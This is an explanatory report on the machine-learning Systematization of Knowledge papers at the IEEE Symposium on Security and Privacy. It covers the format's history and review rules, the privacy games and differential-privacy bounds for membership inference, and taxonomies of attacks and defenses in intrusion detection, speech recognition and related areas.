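# Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers on Machine Learning at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

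## What an SoK paper is and which ones concern machine learning

A Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) paper evaluates, organizes and puts in context existing research on a subject. Reviewers judge it on how well it does this, not on new results. The format comes from computer security. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is an annual conference that started in Oakland, California, in 1980 and is still nicknamed "Oakland". It has accepted SoK papers since 2010, and their titles have begun with "SoK:" since 2013.

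At least sixteen of these papers concern machine learning, in which a computer program learns its behavior from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. The first, from 2010, is about detecting break-ins on computer networks. The two most recent, from 2026, are about attempts to get language models (the systems behind chatbots) to break their safety rules.

### Why the symposium created the category

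The SoK category grew out of discussions at a workshop on the science of security in November 2008, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that collects SoK papers. The workshop took its name from three US government bodies: the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services.

The organizers of the 2010 symposium gave their reasons in *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*. People had complained for some time, in business meetings and in the corridors, that the security community "seems to lose memory of things that have been done in the past" and that it produced too many incremental results that did not add up to better understanding. Some blamed the publishing system because the leading security conferences, including this one, looked for novel contributions and offered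 no prominent place for a careful account of an existing field.

The organizers expected to accept two to four SoK papers and would rather accept none than accept papers of doubtful value. The same program committee (the researchers who review submissions) would read SoK and research papers, but under separate criteria and without weighing one kind against the other. Because the SoK deadline fell six days after the deadline for ordinary research papers, the organizers warned that they would reject without review any late research papers submitted as SoK papers. They could only hope that colleagues would treat an SoK paper as equal to a research paper in hiring and tenure decisions.

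The symposium accepted five SoK papers that first year, though the organizers had expected at most four. One was Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World*, on machine learning for network intrusion detection.

### What the symposium asks for

The wording of the call for SoK papers has changed since the early years. *IEEE Papers*, a compilation of SoK abstracts from 2010 to 2012, reproduces an early version, which welcomed "survey papers that provide useful perspectives on major research areas". The call also invited papers that support or challenge long-held beliefs with compelling evidence, and papers that extensively and realistically evaluate competing approaches to a specific problem. It asked authors to identify and rank open problems so that other researchers would know where to focus.

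The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has narrower criteria for SoK papers in its 2027 call. A suitable paper offers an important new viewpoint on an established, major research area, supports or challenges a long-held belief in such an area, or presents a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy. In this literature, a taxonomy is a classification of attacks or defenses by stated properties. The committee may reject a survey without such insights before full review. The 2026 call used the same wording.

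A plain survey was once welcome if its perspective was useful, but it now risks early rejection. A less obvious change is that taxonomy has replaced comparative evaluation in the last item on the list. This matters for the machine-learning papers because several of them depend on re-running published methods under common conditions. The early call explicitly invited such work. Under the present wording, it has to be presented as the test of a belief, such as the belief that a hidden mark in a model survives attempts to remove it.

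The full program committee reviews SoK papers and holds them to the same standards as research papers. It accepts them based on their treatment of existing work and their value to the community. Some SoKs also contain new experiments, but the committee did not accept them for those experiments, because the symposium explicitly excludes new research results from the grounds for acceptance.

Authors mark a submission as an SoK in the title and with a checkbox on the form. SoK papers have the same page limits as other papers, 13 pages of text plus up to 5 pages for references and appendices, except that their references do not count toward the limit. In 2010, the length rules were identical for both kinds of paper.

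### Meta-reviews

Since the 2024 symposium, accepted papers of both kinds have included a meta-review in the final PDF, in which the program committee gives its reasons for accepting the paper and the concerns it still has in fewer than 500 words. The authors may add a reply with the same word limit.

The calls for papers show that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy dropped its "conditional accept" decision for 2024. Under that decision, still in use for 2023, a shepherd (a reviewer who oversees revisions) checked that the authors had made the minor changes the reviewers wanted. The 2024 symposium offered only acceptance or rejection, and later calls refer readers to its website for the reasons. The stated aims are to make the process more transparent and to put tighter limits on the changes reviewers can request.

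Authors see a draft of the meta-review when they learn that their paper was accepted, and may then fix some or all of the problems it lists. If they fix one well enough, the shepherd deletes it from the text. The printed concerns are therefore only those that remained after revision, and a short list can mean that the paper was strong or that it was revised diligently. Eight of the sixteen machine-learning SoKs appeared before 2024, and readers have no meta-review for those.

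### Some basic terms

A machine-learning *model* is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model does well on a collection of examples, the *training data*. The training data for a spam filter consists of messages people have labeled as spam or not spam, while a language model trains mostly on very large amounts of text.

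A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records to predict a disease. One attacker wants to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, already knows what that record contains, and can send the model queries. Another wants the model to miss the disease in a particular scan and can alter the scan slightly. A third can add false records to the training data. A defense against the first attacker may do nothing against the other two, so a claim that a defense works means little without a stated threat model.

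*Model access* is a large part of a threat model. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return only an answer, while others add a confidence score, which reveals more. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, as does anyone who downloads a fully released model. White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so a defense that withstands them is a stronger result than one that withstands only queries, which may still fail against someone who has the parameters.

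### Which papers count as machine learning

The curated list *SoK Papers in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* contains 82 papers for 2010 to 2024 but is incomplete for 2025. It has five papers for that year, while the bibliography website researchr indexes twelve. Two of the missing seven concern machine learning, one on watermarks for AI-generated content and one on classifiers of encrypted network traffic. The official IEEE table of contents (2025) also includes the traffic classifier paper, in a session on network security, and lists a third paper, on auditing the use of copyrighted datasets, under "ML Defenses".

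Two entries are certain for 2026. One evaluates guardrails, the filters that developers put around a language model to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to make the model break its safety rules). The other is about the robustness of the models themselves. It is in the top group of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Accepted Artifacts* for that year, which means evaluators confirmed that its code and data are public, that they work, and that they reproduce the paper's results. There may be more 2026 entries, since that list covers only papers with confirmed artifacts.

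What counts as a machine-learning paper is partly a matter of choice. The symposium's 2026 call lists four machine-learning topics: privacy of data in learning systems, integrity and availability of those systems, novel attacks on them, and verification of their security properties. In all four, the learning system is something to attack or protect, which would exclude Sommer and Paxson, who studied machine learning as a security tool. The table below is broader and includes any paper that examines a learned model, its training data, or a guarantee that developers use in training.

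The 2020 paper is the loosest fit. It covers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far one person's record can change the output of an algorithm. This limit applies to census tables as much as to neural networks, but it is also the standard guarantee for training on private data. This report leaves out SoKs on website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting. The eavesdropper usually trains a classifier, but the papers are about how to disguise the traffic. The 2023 paper on fingerprinting could still reasonably be included.

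| Year | Paper | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | *Outside the Closed World* | Why do network operators rarely use machine learning to detect intrusions, despite so much research on it? |
| 2020 | *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* | Is differential privacy a statement about cause and effect or about statistical association? |
| 2021 | *The Faults in our ASRs* | Which attacks threaten speech recognition and speaker identification? |
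| 2022 | *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* | Do hidden ownership marks in image classifiers survive attempts to remove them? |
| 2023 | *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* | How do the various definitions of leaking training data relate to one another? |
| 2023 | *Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* | Which methods can prove that small changes to an input will not change a prediction? |
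| 2023 | *Cryptographic Neural-Network Computation* | How can parties compute with a neural network while keeping their data secret? |
| 2023 | *Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* | How can people stop facial recognition systems from identifying them? |
| 2024 | *Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* | Can attackers manipulate the explanations that accompany a model's predictions? |
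| 2024 | *Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* | How can artificial data replace real records without exposing the people in them? |
| 2024 | *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* | Does a defense against one risk make other risks better or worse? |
| 2025 | *Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* | How can owners of a dataset find out whether someone trained a model on it? |
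| 2025 | *Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* | How can hidden signals make AI-generated text and images recognizable? |
| 2025 | *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* | How well do learned classifiers recognize encrypted traffic? |
| 2026 | *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* | How well do guardrails stop jailbreaks, and at what cost? |
| 2026 | *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* | How well do language models withstand jailbreaks? |

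*SoK Papers in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists 38 SoKs for 2011 to 2019, and by this rule none of them is about machine learning. Ten of the 39 for 2020 to 2024 are about machine learning, as are three of the twelve in the 2025 proceedings. The format probably explains part of this pattern, since authors can only systematize a literature that already exists. That would also explain why language models do not appear in the titles until 2026.

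### SoK papers at other conferences

*Other Conferences with SoK Papers* lists 29 venues, from large conferences to small workshops, that have adopted the SoK format since 2010. Four of them matter most for machine learning: the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (Euro S&P), the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) and the USENIX Security Symposium. SaTML has had SoKs since its first edition in 2023 and USENIX Security since 2024. The list gives 2016 as the start year for both Euro S&P and PETS, but the collection in *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* begins with 2017 for Euro S&P and 2019 for PETS. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) is a more recent addition and now appears in the venue menu of *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine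 Learning*.

All of these venues use the same prefix, so it is easy to credit a paper to the wrong one. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, sounds like the founding paper of the table above, but it appeared at Euro S&P, a separate conference despite the name. In 2020 the Oakland symposium published the paper on differential privacy as a causal property, and PETS published *SoK: Differential privacies*. A second SoK on machine learning for intrusion detection, from 2023, also appeared at Euro S&P. An author may also publish SoKs at more than one venue. Vasisht Duddu is the first author of the 2024 paper on unintended interactions in the table, but *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), by Duddu and colleagues, appeared at USENIX Security.

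## Formal definitions and proofs: privacy games

A trained model can reveal information about its training data. For example, an attacker who works out that someone's record was used to train the hospital model described above learns that this person was a patient. Researchers had published many attacks of this kind by 2022, but they stated the attacker's goals and abilities in subtly different ways, so their results were hard to compare and risky to combine.

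In *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) collected the formal definitions from peer-reviewed papers that cited either of two early works on the subject, and rewrote them in one notation as privacy games. A *privacy game* is a probabilistic experiment in which a challenger trains a model and an adversary tries to infer something about the training data. Cryptographers have long defined security this way. The paper's summary table compares 18 games, half of them variants of *membership inference*, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data.

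### The membership inference game

The basic version, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom et al., 2017), assumes a population of records and a training set of n records.

1. The challenger draws n records independently from the population.
2. The challenger trains a model on them.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin.
4. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training data. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
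5. The adversary receives the record and the model, and guesses how the coin landed. The adversary also knows the training algorithm, the population's distribution and n.

An adversary who ignores the model is right half the time. *Advantage* rescales the success rate so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1:

advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

With a fair coin, the advantage equals the true-positive rate (the share of members that the adversary calls members) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the adversary calls members). If these rates are 60% and 40%, the adversary is right 60% of the time and the advantage is 0.2.

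Small changes to the steps can matter a lot. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, altered step 4 so that the fresh record cannot already be in the training data. This prevents a supposed non-member from being a member by chance, but it can also let an adversary gain an advantage without looking at the model. Suppose one record makes up half the population and all the others are rare. A training set of ten draws will almost certainly include the common record, so under the altered rule it almost never appears as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" whenever it appears has an advantage of about 0.5. Yeom and colleagues had pointed out the problem, and Salem and colleagues use it to show why such details need stating.

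### Five goals, one notation

The same few steps, with some lines changed, describe the other attacks.

| Game | What the challenger does | What the adversary receives | What the adversary must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Trains on random records, then picks a member or a fresh record by coin flip | The model and the record | Whether the record is a member |
| Attribute inference | The same | The model and part of the record | The missing part |
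| Property inference | Picks one of two populations by coin flip and trains on records from it | The model and a description of both populations | Which population it was |
| Data reconstruction | Adds one secret record to a fixed dataset and trains | The model and all the other records | The secret record |
| Differential-privacy distinguishing | Lets the adversary choose a dataset and two candidate records, adds one of the two by coin flip and trains | The model | Which candidate it was |

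The attribute inference game differs from the membership game only in its last step. The adversary's advantage is its success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members. An adversary that guesses someone's disease from general medical patterns does equally well on both groups, so it has zero advantage.

The choice of lines also fixes the threat model. The game measures the risk to an average person if the challenger picks the record at random, and the worst case if the adversary picks it, since the adversary will choose an unusual record that the model would handle poorly unless it had trained on it. Step 5 as written gives the adversary white-box access, and allowing only queries makes the access black-box. Letting the adversary add records in step 1 covers attackers who tamper with the training data. Salem and colleagues do not think any one game is best for all purposes, and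 advise researchers to build one that fits their application.

### Which guarantees imply which

Once all the definitions are in one notation, the relations between them can be proved. A *reduction* turns an adversary for one game into an adversary for another. Suppose a reduction turns every adversary for game B into an adversary for game A with at least c times the advantage. If no adversary can get an advantage above p in game A, then none can get an advantage above p/c in game B.

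The easiest reduction to follow is from membership inference to differential-privacy distinguishing. A player in the distinguishing game may choose the dataset and the two candidates freely, so can draw them all at random from the population. The player then gives the trained model and the first candidate to a membership attacker and repeats the attacker's answer. The attacker has the same chance of being right as in the ordinary membership game, so the two advantages are equal and c is 1.

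A *separation* is an example of a training procedure that is safe in one game but highly vulnerable in another, which rules out any general reduction. Salem and colleagues found either a reduction or a separation for all twenty ordered pairs of games. In the table, "yes" means that a training procedure that resists the attack on the left also resists the attack at the top.

| Resists | Membership | Attribute | Reconstruction | Distinguishing | Property |
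|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | yes | yes | yes | – | no |
| Reconstruction | yes | yes | – | no | no |
| Membership | – | yes | no | no | no |
| Attribute | yes | – | no | no | no |
| Property | no | no | no | no | – |

Some of these "yes" entries are weak in practice because c is small. For the step from attribute to membership inference, c is 1/m, where m is the number of values the hidden attribute can take. If the attribute is a blood group with four values, a cap of 0.05 on attribute inference becomes a cap of 0.2 on membership inference. For the step from reconstruction to membership inference, c is one divided by the number of possible records, which makes the result useless for photographs. The step from distinguishing to reconstruction covers only attacks that succeed at least half the time, and it requires that the secret record be hard to guess beforehand.

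A model can resist membership inference and still allow reconstruction, even though reconstruction looks like the harder task. Salem and colleagues prove this with a deliberately trivial "model" that is just the sum of its training records, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With n = 10,000 records, a membership adversary who sees the total learns almost nothing about any one record, and its advantage is at most 1/√n, or 0.01. In the reconstruction game, the adversary already knows the other 9,999 records and can subtract their sum from the total to get the last one exactly. The same subtraction gives an advantage of 1 in the distinguishing game. The results differ because the adversaries start with different knowledge. Salem and colleagues also prove that if the membership adversary knows the other records too, resistance to membership inference does carry over to reconstruction.

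Property inference differs from the rest because it concerns the population rather than any one record. In the example, the total divided by n is a good estimate of the share of ones in the population. Adding enough noise to hide a single record does not prevent this inference, because the noise can stay the same size while the estimate improves as records are added.

### What differential privacy guarantees

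The exact definition of *differential privacy* has two parameters, ε and δ. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs, the probability of an output in that set for one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy.

According to the table, a limit on distinguishing also limits membership inference, attribute inference and, under the conditions above, reconstruction. Salem and colleagues take the limit from Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*:

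advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The proof is short. Write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Differential privacy forces two inequalities on every adversary:

FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

(1 − TPR) + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 − advantage) × (1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and rearranging gives the limit.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, advantage cannot exceed (e − 1)/(e + 1), or about 0.46. The original limit from Yeom and colleagues was e^ε − 1, or about 1.72 here, which rules out nothing because advantage never exceeds 1. Erlingsson and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, had lowered it to 1 − e^(−ε) for δ = 0, or about 0.63. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) derives the same limit on accuracy as Humphries and colleagues in a different way and finds it tight, apart from any slack due to requiring differential privacy on every possible dataset,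 so there is little room for further improvement. Even this limit weakens quickly as ε grows, reaching 0.96 at ε = 4.

### What an average hides

An attack that identifies 1% of members and never flags a non-member has an advantage of only 0.01, even though the members it identifies lose their privacy completely.

Carlini and colleagues made this case against average measures in general. They tested a simple attack that labels a record a member when the model's error on it is low. On a model that classifies small photographs, the attack was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2. But among the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and built an attack that finds ten times as many members as earlier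 ones at such rates.

Salem and colleagues accept the criticism but keep advantage as their measure because it is easy to interpret and connects directly to differential privacy. An advantage computed with members and non-members equally likely also bounds the advantage when one group is more common than the other.

Differential privacy protects members better than the limit on advantage suggests. Erlingsson and colleagues start from an earlier result that the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an adversary with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. An adversary with no false positives can't identify any, so the attack that identifies 1% of members without false positives is impossible, even though its advantage of 0.01 is far below the limit of 0.46.

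### Related records

Step 1 of the game draws records independently, but real records are often related. A hospital's patients, for example, live in the same area, and some belong to the same family. Humphries and colleagues wrote a game for such cases, in which the challenger picks two of several populations at random and trains on records from the first. A member then comes from the training data and a non-member from the second population.

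Humphries and colleagues treated this as a kind of membership inference. In their case study, Salem and colleagues proved that it combines two problems, a relation nobody had noticed before. The adversary's advantage is at most the sum of the largest advantages in ordinary membership inference within one population and in property inference between two populations.

The proof puts an intermediate game between the two, in which the challenger replaces the member with a fresh record from the population that supplied the training data. An adversary who behaves differently after the swap can tell training records from other records of the same population, which is ordinary membership inference. After the swap, neither kind of challenge record comes from the training data, so the adversary can win only by working out which population the model learned from, which is property inference.

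Differential privacy limits the first part of the sum but not the second. This fits the experiments of Humphries and colleagues, who split real datasets into clusters so that members resembled one another more than they resembled non-members. Existing attacks could then identify members perfectly, even when the model was trained with differential privacy.

Related records had already caused a dispute about differential privacy. Some researchers held that the guarantee assumes either independent records or an adversary who already knows every record but one. Others, including its inventors, denied that it assumes either. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, by Tschantz, Sen and Datta (first circulated in 2017 and published at the symposium in 2020), settled this by separating causes from associations. In its example, Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease.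 Byron's answer also carries information about Ada, so someone who sees the results may learn more about her than ε suggests. Limiting that association does require one of the two assumptions. But changing Ada's entry in the database while leaving Byron's alone changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two are related. The paper proves that this causal statement, made for every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy. The definition therefore has no hidden assumption, but it guarantees less than some of its critics wanted.

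### When the test does not match the game

A proof about a game applies only where the game's rules are followed, and tests on language models have often broken those rules. The rules require a researcher to decide at random what goes into the training data, but large models cost too much to train just for a test. Many researchers have instead collected texts after a model's release. They take members from sources that developers commonly train on, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from texts that appeared in the same sources after the training data ends.

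In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, an SoK from the SaTML conference, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed that this breaks step 4, because the two groups of texts come from different distributions. They trained a simple classifier to tell members from non-members by word counts, without using the language model. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

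On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts, a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.99. The attack introduced with that dataset had reached 0.74 on one model. On BookMIA, a set of excerpts from copyrighted books, word counts reached 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the attack. Years such as 2023 distinguished members from non-members in WikiMIA, and spellings such as "didn't" helped to do so in BookMIA. Word counts worked to some degree on every such dataset that Meeus and colleagues could obtain, with a lowest AUC of 0.60.

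One of these datasets came from earlier work by Meeus's team, which had matched old books by original publication date to avoid this problem. Word counts still reached 0.89, even without the first and last tenth of each book, where Project Gutenberg's standard text had changed over time.

The flaw is worse than in Humphries and colleagues' game, where the challenger chooses at random which population to train on, so the adversary needs the model to find out. In the language-model tests, the members are always the older texts, so an adversary can win without any model. At least ten new attacks had relied on such data, so their scores cannot be used to tell whether they detect memorization.

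Meeus and colleagues then re-ran eleven attacks on a model whose developers had set aside test data at random. The AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so none did much better than guessing, including recent attacks reported to outperform older ones. This does not prove that the model memorized nothing, because internet texts repeat one another, and a non-member that the model has partly seen is hard to tell from a member. On average, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data. Removing the overlapping texts can bring the original flaw back, because only unusual non-members remain. After strict removal, a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.86 on GitHub code.

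They propose four remedies, each with a drawback:

- Researchers can use models whose developers held back a random part of the data. Few developers do this, and the overlap remains.
- Developers can insert unique, randomly generated passages into the training data. In one model with such passages, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.54 when each passage appeared 10 times and 0.70 when it appeared 1,000 times. Ordinary text is probably harder to detect.
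- Researchers can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset, with members chosen at random. Results may not carry over to the original training.
- Researchers can compare texts from just before and just after the date on which the training data ends. For research papers one month apart, the AUC of word counts fell to 0.53, from 0.69 in an earlier dataset, and the attacks also fell to near chance. This requires a known date and a source that publishes a lot.

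Whichever remedy they choose, researchers should also report how well a method does without access to the model.

A privacy game runs one step after another, so it does not easily describe federated learning, in which many parties train a model at once. Winning a game also does not prove membership to a third party. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner can answer an accusation that a record was used in training by producing another model that is equivalent for the purposes of membership inference. The method worked for at least 98.8% of the records in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% in one of small photographs. It worked even more often against the attacks that do best at low false-positive rates.

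Researchers have continued to amend the games. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) drops the assumption of independent records by drawing the training data from a larger parent dataset, whose records may be related. Carlini and colleagues' recommendation to report the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates has become the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses this rate as a main measure and gives the AUC only for comparison.

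Newer proofs also go beyond an attack's average success. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows that if an algorithm publishes sufficiently accurate estimates of enough averages, a simple test will identify some members of the dataset while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. No test can be sure of finding more than roughly 1/α² members, where α is the error allowed in the estimates. For an error of 0.1, that limit is about 100 people, however large the dataset, because an algorithm could reach that accuracy by using only about 100 records.

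## Threat models and taxonomies drawn from the literature

The proofs about privacy games work because each game defines exactly what the attacker has to find. Most attacks and defenses in machine learning have no definition that precise, so other SoK papers classify the published research instead. Each uses a table to compare a set of papers on a few properties, such as the attacker's goal and model access. Empty cells suggest questions that nobody has studied. Where papers in the same cell report conflicting results, the result probably depends on a condition that some of them left out.

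A cell in such a table may be empty because researchers overlooked the combination, or because they tried it, failed and published nothing. Filled cells can also mislead if the experiments behind them are unsound. The attacks on language models that Meeus and colleagues re-ran would have filled several cells, but their scores came from flawed data.

### Intrusion detection

Sommer and Paxson's paper of 2010 contains an argument rather than a table. Intrusion detection systems either look for the marks of known attacks or learn what normal traffic looks like and report whatever deviates from it. Researchers had published many systems of the learning type, called anomaly detectors, but network operators hardly used them. Sommer and Paxson did not sample this research by a fixed rule. They compared intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as product recommendations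 and spam filtering, and gave five reasons for the difference:

- Learning algorithms are better at recognizing things that resemble their training examples than at spotting something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns mostly from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This is the "closed world" of the paper's title.
- Errors are expensive. A bad book recommendation costs a shop little, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
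- An unusual connection is not necessarily an attack. Operators need to know what an alarm means for their own network, where local policy may allow something that another network forbids.
- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods, so it is hard to say what counts as normal.
- Sound evaluation is difficult. Real traffic contains private information that its owners rarely release, and the standard public datasets were already about ten years old.

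Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless connections. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Although the detector classifies 99% of connections correctly, it is of little use to an analyst who has to check about 10,000 alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

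Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for network intrusion detection to target a narrow, well-defined type of attack and to find out what a detector has learned, because a good score does not show how the detector achieved it. They did not conclude that machine learning was unsuitable for the task.

### Speech and speaker recognition

Much of the vocabulary in later SoKs comes from a 2018 Euro S&P paper by Papernot and colleagues. They sort attacks by goal, capability and stage. An attacker may want to learn about the model or its training data, cause wrong outputs, or make the system unusable. During training, the attacker's capabilities range from reading the data to altering it, and after training they range from black-box to white-box access. Adding false records to the training data is called *poisoning*, and altering an input to fool a trained model is called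 *evasion*.

Most research on evasion concerned images. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah et al., 2021) examines whether that research also applies to systems that transcribe speech or identify speakers. It surveys the published attacks and defenses for these systems and finds that all the attacks are evasion attacks. In a typical attack, the owner of a voice assistant hears music or noise, but the assistant transcribes it as a command to unlock the door.

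The usual way to build such a recording is by optimization. The attacker starts with audio x and searches for a change δ that minimizes

loss(f(x + δ), y) + c × size(δ)

Here f is the model, y is the transcript the attacker wants, and c sets how heavily the search penalizes audible changes. Attacks on image classifiers use the same formula, but speech systems differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

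An image classifier usually works directly on pixels, but a speech system first cuts the sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and extracts features with fixed formulas that imitate human hearing. The imitation is imperfect, so an attacker with little knowledge of the model can use signal processing to make audio that the system transcribes differently from what people hear. Optimization attacks are harder than on images, because many speech models carry information from one frame to the next and the attacker has to take all the frames into account at once. The system also has to turn a string of characters such as "llo-ockk" into the word "lock", a step with no counterpart in image classification.

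Abdullah and colleagues' taxonomy of audio attacks adds properties that image researchers had not needed. Besides the attacker's goal and knowledge, it covers the method (optimization or signal processing), what a listener hears, and how the audio reaches the system. The last property matters because an attack that succeeds as an audio file may fail when played through a loudspeaker or over a telephone line.

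Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether attacks on speech systems *transfer*, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker without access to a model's parameters train a substitute, attack that, and use the result on the real target. It is common between image classifiers, even very dissimilar ones. The researchers trained separate instances of the same speech system with the same architecture, settings, data split and initial random seed. Attacks optimized against one instance almost never worked on another.

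This result ruled out the most convenient way to attack a speech system without access to its parameters, at least for the systems of 2021. It covers only optimization attacks, so those systems were not necessarily safe from signal-processing attacks, which depend much less on the particular model.

### Faces, explanations and datasets

*Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2023) classifies tools for avoiding facial recognition by the stage of the recognition system they disrupt, from collecting photographs to matching a new face against a database. The stage matters in practice because someone who starts altering photographs before posting them cannot withdraw the ones already in a database.

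Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, cover methods that show which parts of an input, such as pixels, most influenced a prediction. They classify attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system, and by whether the prediction, the explanation or both change. They also arrange the existing definitions of robustness in a hierarchy and find that different authors use the same phrase for different properties.

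Du and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems*, divides auditing methods by whether the owner has to alter the dataset before releasing it. Intrusive methods plant a watermark in the data, and non-intrusive methods look for traces that unaltered data leave in a trained model. Only non-intrusive methods can help an owner whose data are already in circulation.

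### Defenses that change other risks

A defense against one risk can make another worse. For example, developers can protect a model against poisoning by deleting unusual records from the training data, since poisoned records tend to be unusual. But a model retrained without those records memorizes others instead, which makes them easier targets for membership inference.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, looked for unintended interactions between seven defenses and eight risks. They searched Google Scholar, focused on leading venues, followed citations and checked their coverage against earlier surveys. Of the 56 pairs of a defense and a risk, 14 had no research behind them. Nobody had tested four others, on whether watermarking a model makes it leak more private information, so Duddu and colleagues drew an analogy from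 results about poisoning, which resembles the way many watermarks are added to a model.

They conjecture that two properties of trained models explain the side effects. *Overfitting* is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. *Memorization* concerns a single record:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the record) − P(correct label, trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it was trained on it. A model may do well on new data and still memorize a few training records close to its *decision boundary*, the border where its prediction changes.

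Eight factors influence one or both properties:

- Four describe the training data: the number of records, the share of rare classes, the number of attributes per record, and how far the model relies on attributes that stay predictive when the data change.
- Three describe training: how smooth the function is that training minimizes, how far the training records lie from the decision boundary, and how easily an observer can tell the model's outputs apart. The last of these has three versions, for differences between datasets, between groups of people and between models.
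- One describes the model: its capacity, or number of parameters.

The entries for differential privacy show how much a single defense can do outside its original purpose.

| Risk | Effect of differential privacy | Explanation or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Usually higher | Training records end up closer to the decision boundary. Some training settings can have the opposite effect. |
| Poisoning | Disputed | Early work found some protection, but later work traced it to the choice of training settings. |
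| Model theft | Not studied | |
| Membership inference | Lower | Outputs for members and non-members become more alike. The guarantee fails for related records. |
| Data reconstruction | Lower | The outputs carry less information about each record. |
| Attribute inference | Lower | The original study gave no reason. Duddu and colleagues suspect less memorization of sensitive attributes. |
| Distribution (property) inference | Lower | An attacker who knows the training settings can adapt and reverse the effect. |
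| Discrimination | Higher | Accuracy falls most for underrepresented groups. |

Salem and colleagues proved that differential privacy gives no general protection against distribution inference. The entry for this attack is consistent with that proof because the protection it records appeared only against attackers who had not adapted to the defense.

### Predicting the empty cells

Duddu and colleagues also propose a way to predict unstudied interactions between defenses and risks. For each defense and each risk, they recorded which factors rise or fall with it. They predict that a defense will raise a risk if both move a shared factor in the same direction, and lower it if they move the factor in opposite directions. When shared factors give conflicting predictions, an expert decides which factor dominates. They tested two predictions, chosen because they already had code for the attacks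 and defenses involved.

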